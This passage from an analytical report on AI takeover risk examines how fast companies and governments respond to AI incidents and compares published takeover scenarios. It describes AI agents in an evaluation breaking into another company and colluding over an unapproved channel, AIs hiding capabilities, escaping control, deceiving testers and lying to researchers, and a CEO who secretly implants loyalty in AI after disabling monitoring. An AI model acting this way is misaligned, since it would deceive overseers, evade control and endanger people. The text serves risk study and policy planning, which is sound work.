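To stop a takeover, somebody has to notice that something is wrong, believe that it is serious, decide what to do, and act. The response time is the total of these four stages, so one slow stage can make the whole response late.

### OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face

The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 shows how long a company can take to recognise what its own AI has done. OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026) and Axios's *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (August 2026) give these dates:

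- **11–13 July:** AI agents that OpenAI is testing in a cybersecurity evaluation break into Hugging Face.
- **16 July:** Hugging Face discloses the attack.
- **20 July:** OpenAI finds that its own agents were probably responsible, and moves to contain them.
- **18 August:** OpenAI announces a two-week pause in the part of training that prepares its latest models for release.

OpenAI connected the attack to its own agents nine days after it began, when the attack had been public knowledge for four days. In the hypothetical case of a ten-minute takeover, the governments' entire response took nine days.

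OpenAI was relying on the agents being isolated from one another, but METR's August 2026 investigation found that about 1,200 of them had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on a board nobody had approved, and that about 700 had joined the attack. OpenAI learned that the agents weren't isolated only after another company had been hacked.

In some ways this was an easy case. METR judged that the agents were mostly trying to find out how the test scored them, so they had no plan to hold on to what they had broken into. They also ran on OpenAI's computers, where the company could stop them once it knew about the attack. An AI trying to take over would have more reason to hide, and might copy itself elsewhere before anybody traced the attack.

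### The PHP flaws

Defenders moved much faster in October 2026, when governments and companies in many countries took their websites offline because of two flaws in PHP, a programming language used by about 70% of the world's websites. An attacker could use the flaws to take over a web server without a password. According to The Korea Times' *Websites go dark worldwide as AI exposes critical security flaws* (2026), the details leaked on Tuesday 20 October and PHP's volunteer developers released a fix on Wednesday. The US National Security Agency told organisations to install it immediately or disconnect. France's cybersecurity agency asked local governments to take their sites down, and Dutch, Belgian and Australian government sites also went offline.

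This took about a day, partly because disconnecting a website is simple. The owner doesn't need to know who might attack, and can reconnect it later. Defenders had also been preparing for weeks. The security firm Calif found the flaws on 1 August, more than 11 weeks before the fix came out, and the White House heard about them on the Friday before the leak, according to Formosa Deportiva's *Flaw in PHP computer language leads to shutdown of websites around world*.

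Repairing the servers took longer than disconnecting them. Twelve hours after the disclosure, owners had updated about one in a thousand of the 167 million PHP installations tracked by the security company Qualys, according to UA.News' *SANS raises cyber threat level for first time since 2021*. Meanwhile, the internet company Cloudflare saw thousands of attempted attacks in the ten hours before the announcement, tens of thousands in the next 45 minutes and millions soon afterwards, according to The Free Press Journal's *Internet Is Going Into Lockdown*. Mediafax's *Site-uri guvernamentale din Europa, închise după descoperirea unor vulnerabilități cu ajutorul AI* reports that one firm counted 2.6 million PHP servers, about 1.5 million of which ran versions with no available fix.

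The defence seems to have worked fairly well. German, Dutch and Japanese officials said none of the attacks they had seen had succeeded. But the security firm watchTowr said it had seen attackers exploiting the flaws, and The Free Press Journal reported a warning that such attacks leave almost no trace. Amazon had caught somebody trying to use the flaws on 17 October, three days before the leak.

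The PHP case is weak evidence that defenders could stop an AI in a day, because Calif told PHP's developers about the flaw it had found. An AI planning a takeover would keep such a flaw secret, so the defenders would learn of it only when the attack began and would have no fix ready.

### How long governments take

A government can notice a problem without knowing its cause. In November 2026, failures affected Microsoft, Chase Bank, air traffic control and the National Security Agency within about a week, according to the Los Angeles Times' *White House taps Kirsten Davies as cyber chief after outages rattle Americans* (2026). Secretary of State Marco Rubio said there was "zero" information linking the failures to one another or to an attacker. Even some of President Trump's firm allies accused the administration of lying or hiding the cause.

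Rubio may well have been right, since unrelated failures sometimes happen close together. But the first days of a real attack might look much the same, with scattered breakdowns that officials have not yet linked. People who don't believe their government's denials of an attack may also doubt its warnings of a real one.

The Cuban missile crisis shows how long a government can take to act even with good evidence and its full attention on the problem. An American spy plane photographed Soviet missile sites on 14 October 1962, about five weeks after the first missiles reached Cuba. Analysts recognised the sites the next day, and President Kennedy learned of them on the 16th. He announced a naval blockade on the 22nd, and it took effect on the 24th. The delay probably helped, because several of his advisers at first wanted air strikes, which could have led to nuclear war.

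An attack on another country's project usually takes longer to arrange. In March 2007, Israeli agents obtained photographs from inside a nuclear reactor that Syria had been building in secret for years. Israeli aircraft destroyed the reactor on 6 September.

| Case | Time until the responders understood | Time from understanding to action |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI and its agents, 2026 | 9 days from the start of the attack | Containment began soon after; OpenAI announced the training pause 29 days later |
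| Governments and the PHP flaws, 2026 | Others had found the flaws 11 weeks earlier | About a day after the leak |
| The United States and the missiles in Cuba, 1962 | About five weeks | 9 days |
| Israel and the Syrian reactor, 2007 | Several years | About six months |

These estimates are rough because they rest on only four cases. A company that controls the computers an AI runs on might take a week or more to understand the problem, but could then probably shut the AI down within hours. A government could order a simple precaution within a day, but would need a week or two for anything that risked a war. A rival state would probably need months to destroy a project abroad, unless it had prepared the attack in advance.

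All of these are too slow to stop a takeover that lasts minutes, unless the warning comes before it starts. They could also be too slow for a takeoff that lasts many months. In the worked example from Chan and colleagues, AI progress reaches ten times today's pace after about 17 months. A rival that needed six months to act would have to understand the danger by month 11. At that point the leader's software would be about ten times as good as at the start, but its data centre would look the same.

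### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

States could respond faster if they decided beforehand what they would do. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) proposes that states threaten to sabotage any project that seems likely to give one state control over the others. It calls the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War, in which neither side dared to start a nuclear war because the other could always retaliate.

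A state would have a ladder of responses, from the mildest to the most dangerous:

1. **Espionage:** it reads the developer's internal messages and gets into staff phones or buildings.
2. **Covert sabotage:** it steals the model weights, quietly spoils a training run or makes chips fail more often.
3. **Open cyberattack:** it deletes code or disables a data centre or the power plant that supplies it.
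4. **Physical attack:** it strikes the data centre or power plant.
5. **Wider conflict:** it attacks many data centres or threatens targets that have nothing to do with AI.

Hendrycks and colleagues think physical attacks would probably be unnecessary, because sabotage is fairly easy. Training runs are unpredictable even when nobody interferes, so a developer might mistake sabotage for an ordinary failure. They also doubt that a state could protect its project. Current defences can't protect an above-ground data centre from hypersonic missiles. An underground one might take three to five times as long to build and cost several hundred billion dollars, and insiders or hackers could still sabotage it.

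The threat works only if rivals see the project and recognise how dangerous it is. They must also be able to damage it badly enough to matter, and have time to do so before the AI can defend itself. The project's leaders have to believe all this before they start, or the threat won't deter them.

Hendrycks and colleagues argue that the great powers are already in this position, but that keeping it stable would take work. They want states to agree on what each step of the ladder means, so that nobody mistakes a small act of sabotage for the start of a war. They suggest building data centres far from cities, and letting rivals inspect them so that ordinary AI services don't become targets. They also want states to agree not to fortify data centres, much as the United States and the Soviet Union agreed in a 1972 treaty to limit their defences against each other's missiles.

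### Doubts about the threat

thezvi, in *On MAIM and Superintelligence Strategy*, doubts that this standoff would arise by default. Everyone would have to take superintelligence seriously, and be confident that at least one rival did too and would risk a war over it. North Korea built nuclear weapons because it correctly expected that nobody would go far enough to stop it. A bomb test is also much easier to recognise than an AI that is about to become superintelligent, so a government reluctant to act could tell itself that the moment hadn't come. He worries that a rival's threat might be "real but not believed".

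The United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s, which Hendrycks and colleagues cite as a sign that states contemplate drastic action when a rival is about to gain power. But the United States didn't attack, and China tested its first bomb in October 1964.

The paper answers part of the criticism that others might not believe a state's threat of sabotage. It proposes that states make their readiness to sabotage common knowledge and use the threat to demand inspections. This might help if the takeoff gives them years to negotiate. It doesn't settle how a state would convince others that it was willing to bomb a data centre, which the state itself might not know until it had to decide.

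thezvi also asks what sabotage would achieve. Developers keep backups, and AI systems that check one another's work could make covert interference harder. He isn't confident that sabotage could delay a well-defended project by even a few months, or that a few months would help much. Stuxnet, a computer worm widely attributed to the United States and Israel, supports him to some extent. It probably destroyed about a thousand of Iran's uranium centrifuges around 2009, but Iran replaced them and kept enriching uranium.

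A few months could matter a lot in a race, though. If sabotage delayed a leader with a four-month lead by three months, its rival would be only one month behind. In the worked example, that would reduce the leader's advantage at its ninth doubling from a factor of 23 to a little over three. The delay would help much less if the danger came from the AI itself, because the rival would be close behind with an AI that might be just as dangerous.

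He also doubts that anyone could keep an attack small. A missile strike on data centres might well lead to a full-scale war between nuclear powers. Hendrycks and colleagues accept that the ladder leads to wider conflict, which is why they emphasise cyberattacks and remote sites for data centres. But during the Cold War some countries did the opposite and placed military targets among civilians. A company would also have commercial reasons to put a data centre near customers and existing power lines.

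### Attacking early and hiding

A rival that expects the leader's advantage to become decisive soon has a reason to attack early. This gives the leader a reason to hide its progress, and the secrecy makes the rival more suspicious. A simple game-theory model with invented payoffs shows how these incentives depend on the speed of takeoff.

The leader chooses whether to run its project openly or hide it. The rival knows that something is going on and chooses whether to wait or attack. The rules are:

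- A decisive advantage is worth 10 points to the leader and costs the rival 10.
- An attack costs each side 3 points. It stops an open project 90% of the time and a hidden one 40% of the time.
- Hiding costs the leader 1 point, because it loses customers and can't expand as easily.
- If nothing stops the project, the leader always gains a decisive advantage in a takeoff of days. In a takeoff of years it does so only 10% of the time, because the rival can catch up, steal the technology or negotiate.

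| Leader | Rival | Takeoff of days (leader, rival) | Takeoff of years (leader, rival) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open | Waits | 10, −10 | 1, −1 |
| Open | Attacks | −2, −4 | −2.9, −3.1 |
| Hidden | Waits | 9, −10 | 0, −1 |
| Hidden | Attacks | 2, −9 | −3.4, −3.6 |

For example, an attack on a hidden project fails 60% of the time. In a takeoff of days, the leader can therefore expect to gain 6 points from its chance of winning and lose 3 from the attack and 1 from hiding, for a net gain of 2.

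When takeoff lasts days, the rival does better by attacking, whether the project is open or hidden. The leader knows this and hides, because hiding earns it 2 points and staying open earns it −2. If takeoff lasts years instead, the rival does better by waiting, and the leader has no reason to accept the disadvantages of secrecy. The same two governments could therefore fight if takeoff is fast and stay at peace if it is slow, with no change in how aggressive either one is.

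Between these extremes, the rival's choice depends on how likely it thinks the leader is to gain a decisive advantage. Attacking an open project is worthwhile if that chance is above one in three. A hidden project is harder to hit, so attacking it is worthwhile only if the chance is above three in four. If the rival thinks the chance is one in two, it will attack an open project but not a hidden one, so the leader gains a lot by hiding.

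But the rival has to guess at that chance, and secrecy will affect the guess. It may reason that a harmless project would have nothing to hide, raise its estimate from 50% to 80%, and attack, even if the hidden project was never going to dominate anyone. Rendall and colleagues point out that AI is much harder to count than planes or missiles, so two governments can easily reach different conclusions about who is ahead. They warn that even an unjustified fear of a first strike could make states quick to attack in a crisis.

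A leader that could prove it wouldn't use its AI to dominate others might avoid all this. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think preventive war is especially plausible when a country can't credibly promise not to. A future government could break even a sincere promise, and an AI that escaped its makers wouldn't be bound by it.

The game also shows that MAIM would need detection at least as much as weapons. In a takeoff of days, the leader still expects to gain 2 points from a hidden project that its rival attacks, so the threat doesn't deter it. If attacks stopped hidden projects more than 60% of the time, the leader would expect to lose points by starting one.

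The rival's decision also depends on how much it would lose by attacking. If it would lose 10 points instead of 3, because an attack would probably lead to nuclear war, attacking would never be worthwhile and the leader could ignore the threat. If it would lose very little, it would be tempted to attack on weak suspicions. Hendrycks and colleagues want limited sabotage that is serious enough to deter the leader but unlikely to start a wider war, and nobody has shown that this is possible.

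### Pausing together

States could instead agree to stop or slow down before anyone had a decisive lead. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum describe how supporters of racing see this choice as a prisoner's dilemma. Two countries get 3 points each if both hold back and 2 each if both race, but if only one races, it gets 4 and the other gets nothing. Each country does better by racing whatever the other does, so both race and get 2 points instead of 3.

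They object that racing endangers the winner too, mainly because it leaves less time to make the AI safe. Suppose this danger reduced the value of racing alone from 4 points to 2.5. A country that trusted its rival to hold back would then prefer to hold back too, since it gets 3 points when both do. The two governments would no longer be tempted to cheat, but each would still have to be sure that the other saw the danger the same way.

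Hendrycks and colleagues consider a voluntary pause unrealistic. Armed forces want many of the abilities that would trigger it, such as hacking, and without verification each side would suspect the other of continuing in secret. They think the threat of sabotage could make states accept inspections. They also suggest that AI systems could inspect a developer's code on site and report only whether the developer was building a forbidden model. The developer could then erase the AI inspector so that it couldn't carry away trade secrets, as a human inspector might. But both sides would have to trust the AI inspector, which might be as hard as trusting each other.

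Inspections would also have to keep pace with the research. If research moved at ten times today's speed, a two-week dispute over access to a data centre would allow 20 weeks' worth of progress at today's rate. An agreement would work better if research had to stop automatically while inspectors resolved a dispute.

A pause's scope matters as much as its length. OpenAI's August pause applied to one kind of training, so people could still use existing models. If those models were good enough to improve the software around them or to plan an attack, the danger could continue through a pause in training. Pausing their use would be safer but much more expensive, because customers would lose the service at once.

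### Switching AI off

Hendrycks and colleagues list joint off-switches among the ways to make MAIM more stable. One possible design, which they don't describe, is a chip that needs fresh permission from two governments every day. If either government refused, the chip would stop within 24 hours, and nobody would have to bomb the building or persuade its owner. The governments would still need time to decide. The permission could also expire every ten minutes, which would make the switch fast enough for some very quick takeovers.

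Somebody who broke into such a switch could turn off a country's AI, and a government could threaten to do so during an unrelated dispute. The switch also would not affect older chips that lack it. An AI that expected a shutdown might copy its weights to those chips first, though it would probably have less computing power there.

The switch gets harder to use as people come to depend on AI. Hendrycks and colleagues compare a future economy run by AI with today's power grid, which nobody could turn off without causing enormous harm. In the PHP case, governments were willing to take websites offline for a day because the disruption was modest. If hospitals, banks and food deliveries all relied on the same AI models, officials might spend days deciding whether the danger was real enough to justify a shutdown.

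### The channel between the United States and China

The United States and China would need, more than any other governments, to tell an AI accident from an attack. In September 2026, the White House and the Chinese State Council announced a "bilateral communication channel" for AI incidents, in statements quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). They also set up a regular dialogue on AI's risks and benefits, which is to meet again in November.

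The channel could help if something like the Hugging Face attack crossed a border. Researcher Christopher LaRoche, quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, notes that if AI agents got into sensitive American or Chinese systems, it is unclear how one government would convince the other that it hadn't ordered the attack. A quick call might at least keep the victim from retaliating while both sides investigated.

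Progress on the channel has been slow, but not unusually so. On 11 November, Report's *США и Китай создают прямой канал связи по вопросам искусственного интеллекта* (2026) quoted Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent as saying the two countries were still creating it. Trump and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen on 19 November, and the next day Trump announced that they would set "joint guardrails" on AI. WGCU's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers little results* (2026) says he gave no details of what these would be or when they would apply. In 1963, the hotline between Washington and Moscow took ten weeks from agreement to operation. The United States and China had been working on theirs for about eight weeks when Trump and Xi met.

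In The Straits Times, investor Stephen Wu asks what would count as an incident and who would answer at each end. Possible incidents include a stolen model, an intrusion by AI agents and a market crash, and different officials would handle each. The paper also quotes Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, who considers an AI arms control treaty very unlikely in the foreseeable future.

A working line doesn't guarantee an answer, either. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. In an AI incident, the official who answers might also lack useful information. When Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, OpenAI didn't yet know that its own agents had carried it out, so it couldn't have told the US government, and the US government couldn't have told China.

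### Defence by other AI systems

An AI defender could work as fast as an AI attacker. It might notice an intrusion, disconnect the affected computers and repair the flaw before a person had read the first alert. AI has already made part of this work much faster. Google's security company Wiz said one researcher using AI took a week to do PHP work that would previously have taken a world-class team months, according to CNN's *Websites shut down globally after AI finds cybersecurity flaw*.

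Attackers can use the same tools, and a published fix can show them where the flaw was. Finding many flaws also doesn't mean that few are left. Blaze Media's *A huge vulnerability has put most of the internet's websites open to* (2026) describes another serious flaw in PHP, which researchers using AI found in November. A fix was available, and nobody had reported an attack. The article also cites a count of 100,000 software vulnerabilities published in the first 322 days of 2026, or about 310 a day. The first 100,000 on record took more than 18 years. AI may be able to write fixes that fast, but people still have to install them, and many owners of old servers never will.

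A defender also has to be about as capable as the attacker, or at least have an easier job. If the leading company's unreleased model attempted a takeover, everyone else would be defending with weaker AI. They could partly compensate by protecting fewer systems and keeping the most important ones off the network. Inside the company, the defender might be a copy of the attacker and might cooperate with it, as the agents at Hugging Face cooperated even though OpenAI had meant to keep them apart. An older, weaker model might be easier to trust, but the attacker might also fool it more easily.

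People would have to decide how much the defenders could do without permission. Bessent said Trump and Xi agreed in Shenzhen that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). This rule reduces the risk that a software error starts a war, but it means a military response takes at least as long as a person needs to approve it. Governments could keep the rule for weapons and still let AI cut network connections or suspend accounts by itself, since they could reverse those steps if the AI was wrong.

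## How the main scenarios play out

Several writers have told the story of a takeover from beginning to end. A complete story is useful for checking whether the takeoff, the secrecy and the seizure of power fit together in one order of events, but it isn't a forecast. If a story needs ten things to happen and each has an independent 80% chance, all ten have only about an 11% chance of happening, although other routes might lead to the same result. Sarma and colleagues recommend treating AI scenarios as defence planners treat a possible war over Taiwan, which they prepare for even though they disagree about how likely it is.

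### Bostrom's four phases

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom divides an AI takeover into four phases. In the first, scientists doing ordinary research build what he calls a seed AI, which can improve itself, initially with a lot of help from its programmers. In the second, it becomes better than its programmers at designing AI, and an intelligence explosion follows. The AI can then give itself whatever other abilities it lacks, such as persuasion, hacking, strategy and inventing new technology.

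Next, the AI prepares in secret. It makes a plan, hides how capable it has become and pretends to be cooperative. If its makers have kept it off the internet, it persuades one of them to connect it or finds a technical way out. It can then gather computing power, earn or steal money, and get people or laboratory robots to do physical work for it. Its makers know the project exists but don't know about the plan, and outsiders may not know about either.

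The last phase starts when the AI is strong enough to stop hiding. Bostrom suggests this phase might begin with a strike against humanity. In his example, the AI has already spread tiny self-copying machines around the world, too thinly to detect. At a set time they multiply and produce nerve gas or mosquito-like robots everywhere at once. He doesn't say how long this would take, but a simultaneous attack would leave almost no time to respond. He also mentions slower methods, such as manipulating politics and financial markets.

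The strike depends on molecular machines of the kind that Drexler and Smalley argued about, but the second phase matters more, because that is where the AI gets all its other abilities. In *Taking superintelligence seriously*, Brundage (2015) quotes the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, who had doubts about this phase. Bengio said AI research might hit a wall of rapidly growing complexity, which might also explain why whales and elephants have bigger brains than people without being superintelligent. The result could be computers that are as smart as people but have quicker access to knowledge. Bengio has since become much more worried about AI, but nobody has shown where such a wall would be or ruled one out.

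An AI might also take over with human allies. In the comments under Grace's reading-group post, Fox offered the Spanish conquests of the Aztecs and Incas as cases in which a few hundred men with better technology defeated empires of millions. Others replied that the Spanish had help from disease and local rebels. Kokotajlo answered that an AI would have help too, and that its takeover might look like a world war between human factions, with the AI advising one of them and somehow in charge at the end. Such a takeover would probably be slow. Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in early 1519 and didn't take the Aztec capital for good until August 1521.

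### An escaped AI and a pandemic

Yudkowsky and his MIRI colleague Nate Soares tell a more detailed story in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. A company called Galvanic has trained a model, Sable, that gets much better at hard problems when it uses more chips at once. Before releasing it, the company lets Sable work on difficult mathematics for 16 hours on 200,000 chips, which is as much computing as one chip could do in about 365 years. During the run, Sable works out that it could achieve more if people didn't control it. It does most of its thinking in a form that people can't read, so the staff don't notice.

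Galvanic then lets businesses use Sable, and the AI copies itself onto computers the company doesn't control. The escaped copy obtains money, rents chips and recruits people to help. It doesn't build a smarter successor straight away, because it can't be sure the successor would share its goals.

Sable eventually releases a virus that causes cancer in huge numbers of people. Outsiders don't know who caused the pandemic. They give Sable more computing power because it is good at designing treatments, and they build robots to replace the workers who have died. Sable uses these resources to become far more intelligent, and in the end everybody dies.

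Yudkowsky and Soares are confident about the ending without predicting these particular events, just as a weak chess player can be confident of losing to a champion without knowing the moves. The story therefore can't prove their case, but it shows how long a takeover could take without anyone stopping it. The run that makes Sable dangerous lasts one night, and the rest of the takeover takes much longer.

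The scenario depends heavily on that one night, because Galvanic's earlier models couldn't plan an escape and this one can escape without leaving a trace. Christiano thinks weaker models would have tried first and failed. The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face are some evidence for this, since they broke out of a test clumsily enough for the company to notice within days. But METR didn't think they were trying to gain power, so they may be weak evidence about an AI that is. OpenAI also took nine days to connect the attack to its own agents, which would have been enough time for Sable.

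### The race between OpenBrain and China

The best-known recent scenario is *AI 2027*, which Kokotajlo, the blogger Scott Alexander and three colleagues published in April 2025. It follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain, whose rivals are three to nine months behind. China steals OpenBrain's best model early in 2027, and the US government finds out and gets more involved with the company.

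By March, OpenBrain's new model, Agent-3, codes better than any person. The company runs 200,000 copies, which do as much work as 50,000 of the best human programmers would at 30 times normal speed. Research on algorithms becomes only four times as fast, because experiments also need computing power and each added programmer helps less than the last. By June, researchers wake each morning to another week's worth of progress.

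In the May chapter of *AI 2027*, few people outside OpenBrain know how far its AI has advanced. The president and his advisers have seen an early version of Agent-3, but the public doesn't yet have access to its predecessor. OpenBrain had agreed to share its models with the UK's AI Security Institute before deployment, but it counts only external releases as deployment, so the British government learns nothing. Under new security rules, OpenBrain pushes out some employees who worry about safety, fearing that they might become whistle-blowers. Meanwhile, a spy is still passing research secrets to Beijing.

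In September, Agent-4 arrives. According to a summary in AI Safety Newsletter's *AI Frontiers*, 300,000 copies, each thinking about 50 times as fast as a person, make a year's worth of progress in algorithms every week. At the top of the scenario's scale, research would run 2,000 times as fast as it would without AI, so a year of progress would take about four and a half hours, and two weeks of progress would take ten minutes. The scenario reaches this speed only after many months of acceleration.

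OpenBrain's researchers then discover that their AI has been lying to them about research that could expose its real goals. The news leaks and causes a public outcry. A small group of company leaders and defence officials has to decide whether to go back to a less capable model. The evidence is frightening but uncertain, China is a few months behind, and most of the group would lose power by slowing down. The story splits here into two endings.

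In the race ending of *AI 2027*, development continues. The government puts the AI to work in the armed forces and in policymaking, and the AI cites the race with China to justify wider use. Factories build huge numbers of robots. In mid-2030, the AI releases a dozen biological weapons that silently infect almost everyone, then triggers them with a chemical spray. Most people die within hours, and drones kill the survivors.

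In the slowdown ending, the government combines the leading American projects and brings in outside researchers. The researchers switch to a design in which the AI writes out its reasoning in words, so they can catch deception as it develops. The superintelligence they build obeys a committee of company leaders and officials. China's AI, which is weaker and has its own goals, accepts a deal for resources in distant space. The committee happens to use its power fairly well, but even in this hopeful ending, a small group controls the future.

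In the race ending, people have more than two years of warning between the leak and the attack, far longer than governments needed to respond to the missiles in Cuba or the PHP flaws. The warning doesn't help because they ask the AI for advice, and it can persuade them that nothing is wrong. Every week without a disaster makes them trust it more.

In *My response to AI 2027* (2025), Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, doubts that a biological weapon would so easily kill everyone if people had advanced AI on their side too. They might use it to clean the air in buildings, detect new viruses quickly and design treatments. Kokotajlo replied in the comments under *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027* that in the race ending people never find out how to make an AI loyal to them. Both may be right, because they describe different cases. Better air filters would make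 an attack harder, but they would help much less if the AI planning the attack had designed them.

### How AI 2027 compares with events

A July 2025 note in *AI 2027* puts its median forecast for an AI that surpasses the best human programmers a year and a half later than at publication, while keeping 2027 as a serious possibility. Early in 2026, the AI Futures Project graded the scenario's predictions for 2025 and judged that measurable progress had run at roughly 65% of the predicted pace, while most of the less measurable predictions were on schedule. If everything kept to that slower pace, the superintelligence that the scenario places at the end of 2027 would arrive around mid-2029.

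METR found that in October 2026 Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before. In the story, research at OpenBrain reaches four times its normal speed five months later. The two figures don't measure the same thing, since METR's covers all progress in the models and OpenBrain's covers only algorithms, but they suggest that reality is somewhat behind the story and moving in the same direction.

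Real companies have so far been more open than OpenBrain. Anthropic told investors that it had crossed its own threshold for AI-driven acceleration, and METR described two of Anthropic's unreleased models within months of their training. But the loophole over the word "deployment" is realistic, because many real rules on reporting a model's abilities also apply only once a company releases the model.

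### The chief executive who never needs a coup

In *AI 2027*, either the AI or a committee ends up in charge. *How an AI company CEO could quietly take over the world*, which Alex Kastner wrote for the AI Futures Project in October 2025, has the same fictional company and pace of progress, but the company's CEO alone ends up in charge.

In July 2027, OpenBrain's chief executive expects the government to take over or restrict his company soon. He has private access to a version of Agent-3 that never refuses a request and keeps no record of conversations. He asks it whether he could make the company's future AIs secretly loyal to him. It says it could do this if someone switched off some of the monitoring systems and gave it access to certain databases and computers.

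The chief executive gives the order in August. Chinese spies have recently turned up at the company, so he claims to be running a confidential investigation and asks a few obedient employees for the access he lacks. Copies of Agent-3 then retrain the other AIs on examples that the copies have prepared. Agent-4 appears to follow the company's published rules, and nobody else notices that its real aim is to serve him.

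Government oversight soon removes his special access, but too late to matter. Agent-4 passes the loyalty on to its successor, Agent-5. In early 2028 the government merges all the American projects into OpenBrain's. The heads of the other companies are suspicious and get permission to test Agent-5 with their own AIs. Agent-5 recognises the tests and deceives the testers, and officials dismiss the remaining complaints as envy.

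Agent-5 then spreads through the economy and writes code for the army's autonomous weapons, with hidden flaws that the Pentagon misses. It promotes the chief executive on social media and quietly undermines his opponents. A friend of the chief executive wins the 2028 presidential election and makes him an adviser. He could probably use the weapons to stage a coup, but he doesn't need to. Over the following years he becomes the real ruler, while the president and Congress keep their titles.

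There is never an open move, so the inequality introduced earlier is hard to apply. The crucial step takes a few weeks in August 2027, and the government can't respond because it doesn't detect it. Most people then have years to notice, but nobody who does can prove it. He doesn't quite take over the world. China keeps its own superintelligence and negotiates with him over how to divide space, so he lacks a decisive strategic advantage in Bostrom's sense. Kastner thinks a complete takeover might be the more likely outcome if the American AI were much more powerful than China's and defence weren't far easier than attack.

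The AI Futures Project's members guess that there is a 2% to 20% chance that a chief executive uses AI to become dictator, assuming AI itself doesn't take over first. For someone who gives an AI takeover a 50% chance, the overall chance would be 1% to 10%. Kastner calls the story one of a few that seem about equally likely to him.

He acknowledges that the story assumes developers can give an AI the goals they want but can't check afterwards what goals it has. He also admits that these two assumptions are in tension. If the chief executive can't inspect the AI's goals either, he can't know whether it is loyal or only using him, and the two cases would look the same from the outside. The story also requires one company to be well ahead and its leader to want power.

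One commenter on *How an AI company CEO could quietly take over the world* doubts that small political nudges would be enough to put one man in power, because many people compete hard for it. The commenter also doubts that TikTok could ever have put a much more pro-Chinese politician into office, even though it influenced what millions of people watched. Larger interventions would be easier to notice. An AI that also advised politicians would have more influence than a video app, but the political part of the story still seems weaker than the part inside the company, where a few people can switch off the monitoring.

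Kastner thinks a government that took the danger seriously could prevent this kind of takeover, and more easily than it could prevent an AI from developing goals of its own. The government could require monitoring that no employee, including the chief executive, can switch off. It could also ban private versions that never refuse a request, and divide knowledge of the security system so that no one person or AI understands all of it.

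### Losing control without a seizure

Christiano's *What failure looks like* (2019) describes a future that doesn't centre on a plot to seize power. In the first half, AI gets very good at achieving what people can measure, which is often not quite what they want. A police department might use it to reduce reported crime without reducing actual crime, and an investor might use it to increase wealth on paper without gaining real control over resources. Each system looks successful. As AI takes over more decisions, people gradually lose the ability to understand their institutions or correct their course.

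In the second half, some AI systems pursue influence for themselves, because systems that behaved this way did well in training. They are useful most of the time, so people keep using them. People fix the small failures they see, which leaves the systems that are better at hiding. Then a war, a natural disaster or a serious cyberattack causes many of them to fail or stop cooperating at once, and people can't recover. This breakdown could be fast, even though the dependence behind it took years to build.

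This scenario requires neither secrecy nor a lead by any one company. There are years of warning but never a clear day to act, and anyone who gives up AI early falls behind competitors who don't. This fits Christiano's doubts about a sudden takeover. In a 2014 comment under Grace's post, he calculated that a billion-dollar project that became a thousand times more productive would still be smaller than the world's armed forces. If the project got rich, he thought, a government was more likely to confiscate its assets than to fall victim to it. He expected AI to give one project a decisive advantage only if its abilities rose very fast and took most of the world by surprise.

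### What people do when they play it out

Researchers use war games to see what people decide in such situations. *Infinite Potential*, a RAND report by Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues (2025), describes four runs of a two-hour game called Robot Insurgency. The players act as the senior officials who advise the US president on national security. In the first turn, a huge cyberattack has hit vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems, killing 26 people in Los Angeles, and nobody knows who did it. In the second turn, set a week later, the players learn that AI agents outside anyone's control carried out the attack and are now spreading around the world and taking over factories.

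Players in every run got stuck on who was responsible. They wanted to prepare for a wider conflict, perhaps around Taiwan, if China had attacked, but they wanted China's help at once to lock down networks if an AI had escaped, and they couldn't do both. They found some steps that made sense in either case, such as protecting military communications, isolating suspect data centres and preparing to disable dangerous robots.

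They also lacked basic tools. They didn't know which systems were most at risk, how to switch off some machines without switching off all of them, or whether the government could do it at all. Many thought an effective response might be nearly impossible once the AI had spread as far as it had in the second turn. They wanted a plan written before a crisis and faster ways to analyse an unfamiliar AI, probably with help from AI companies.

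European officials ran into similar problems. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) reports that international negotiations were too slow to help during the simulated crisis and that governments depended on whatever the developer chose to tell them.

Other games cover the years before a crisis. In Intelligence Rising, players run governments and AI companies and choose what to research and which rules to adopt. In 2024, its designers reported on 43 games played over four years. Races between players tended to make the situation less stable. Players often reached international agreements but found them hard to keep in force, and the theft of AI systems could change who was ahead. The AI Futures Project runs an exercise in which one player takes the role of the AI. *AI 2027* drew on about 25 such exercises, and the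 game and the scenario share many assumptions, so a similar race among a new group of players is only weak evidence for the scenario.

A game is good at revealing what people don't know and what they wish they had prepared. It can't show how likely the crisis is, because the designers decided it would happen. Robot Insurgency also didn't measure how long it would take to identify a rogue AI, because the week between turns was scripted. OpenAI's nine days in July are better evidence of that, though they are only one case.

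The results also depend on who played. By RAND's count, 17 of the 50 people in the four runs were current or former officials, and the rest were analysts. One run had a single official and 11 analysts. In a real crisis, officials would be frightened, short of sleep and worried about their careers, which might make them slower or more reckless. Four runs are also very few. If governments would make a particular mistake one time in five, there is about a 41% chance that it wouldn't appear in any of the four. RAND has since run larger sets. *Infinite Potential* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) describes ten exercises on an AI-designed virus, with 119 participants, and RAND's Center for the Geopolitics of AGI says it has run hundreds of simulations.

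### The scenarios compared

Only Bostrom's scenario leaves room for a takeoff of minutes. Several entries below are estimates, because the scenarios don't all give dates.

| Scenario | Length of takeoff | Secrecy | Warning time | Execution time | Assumption that does most of the work |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
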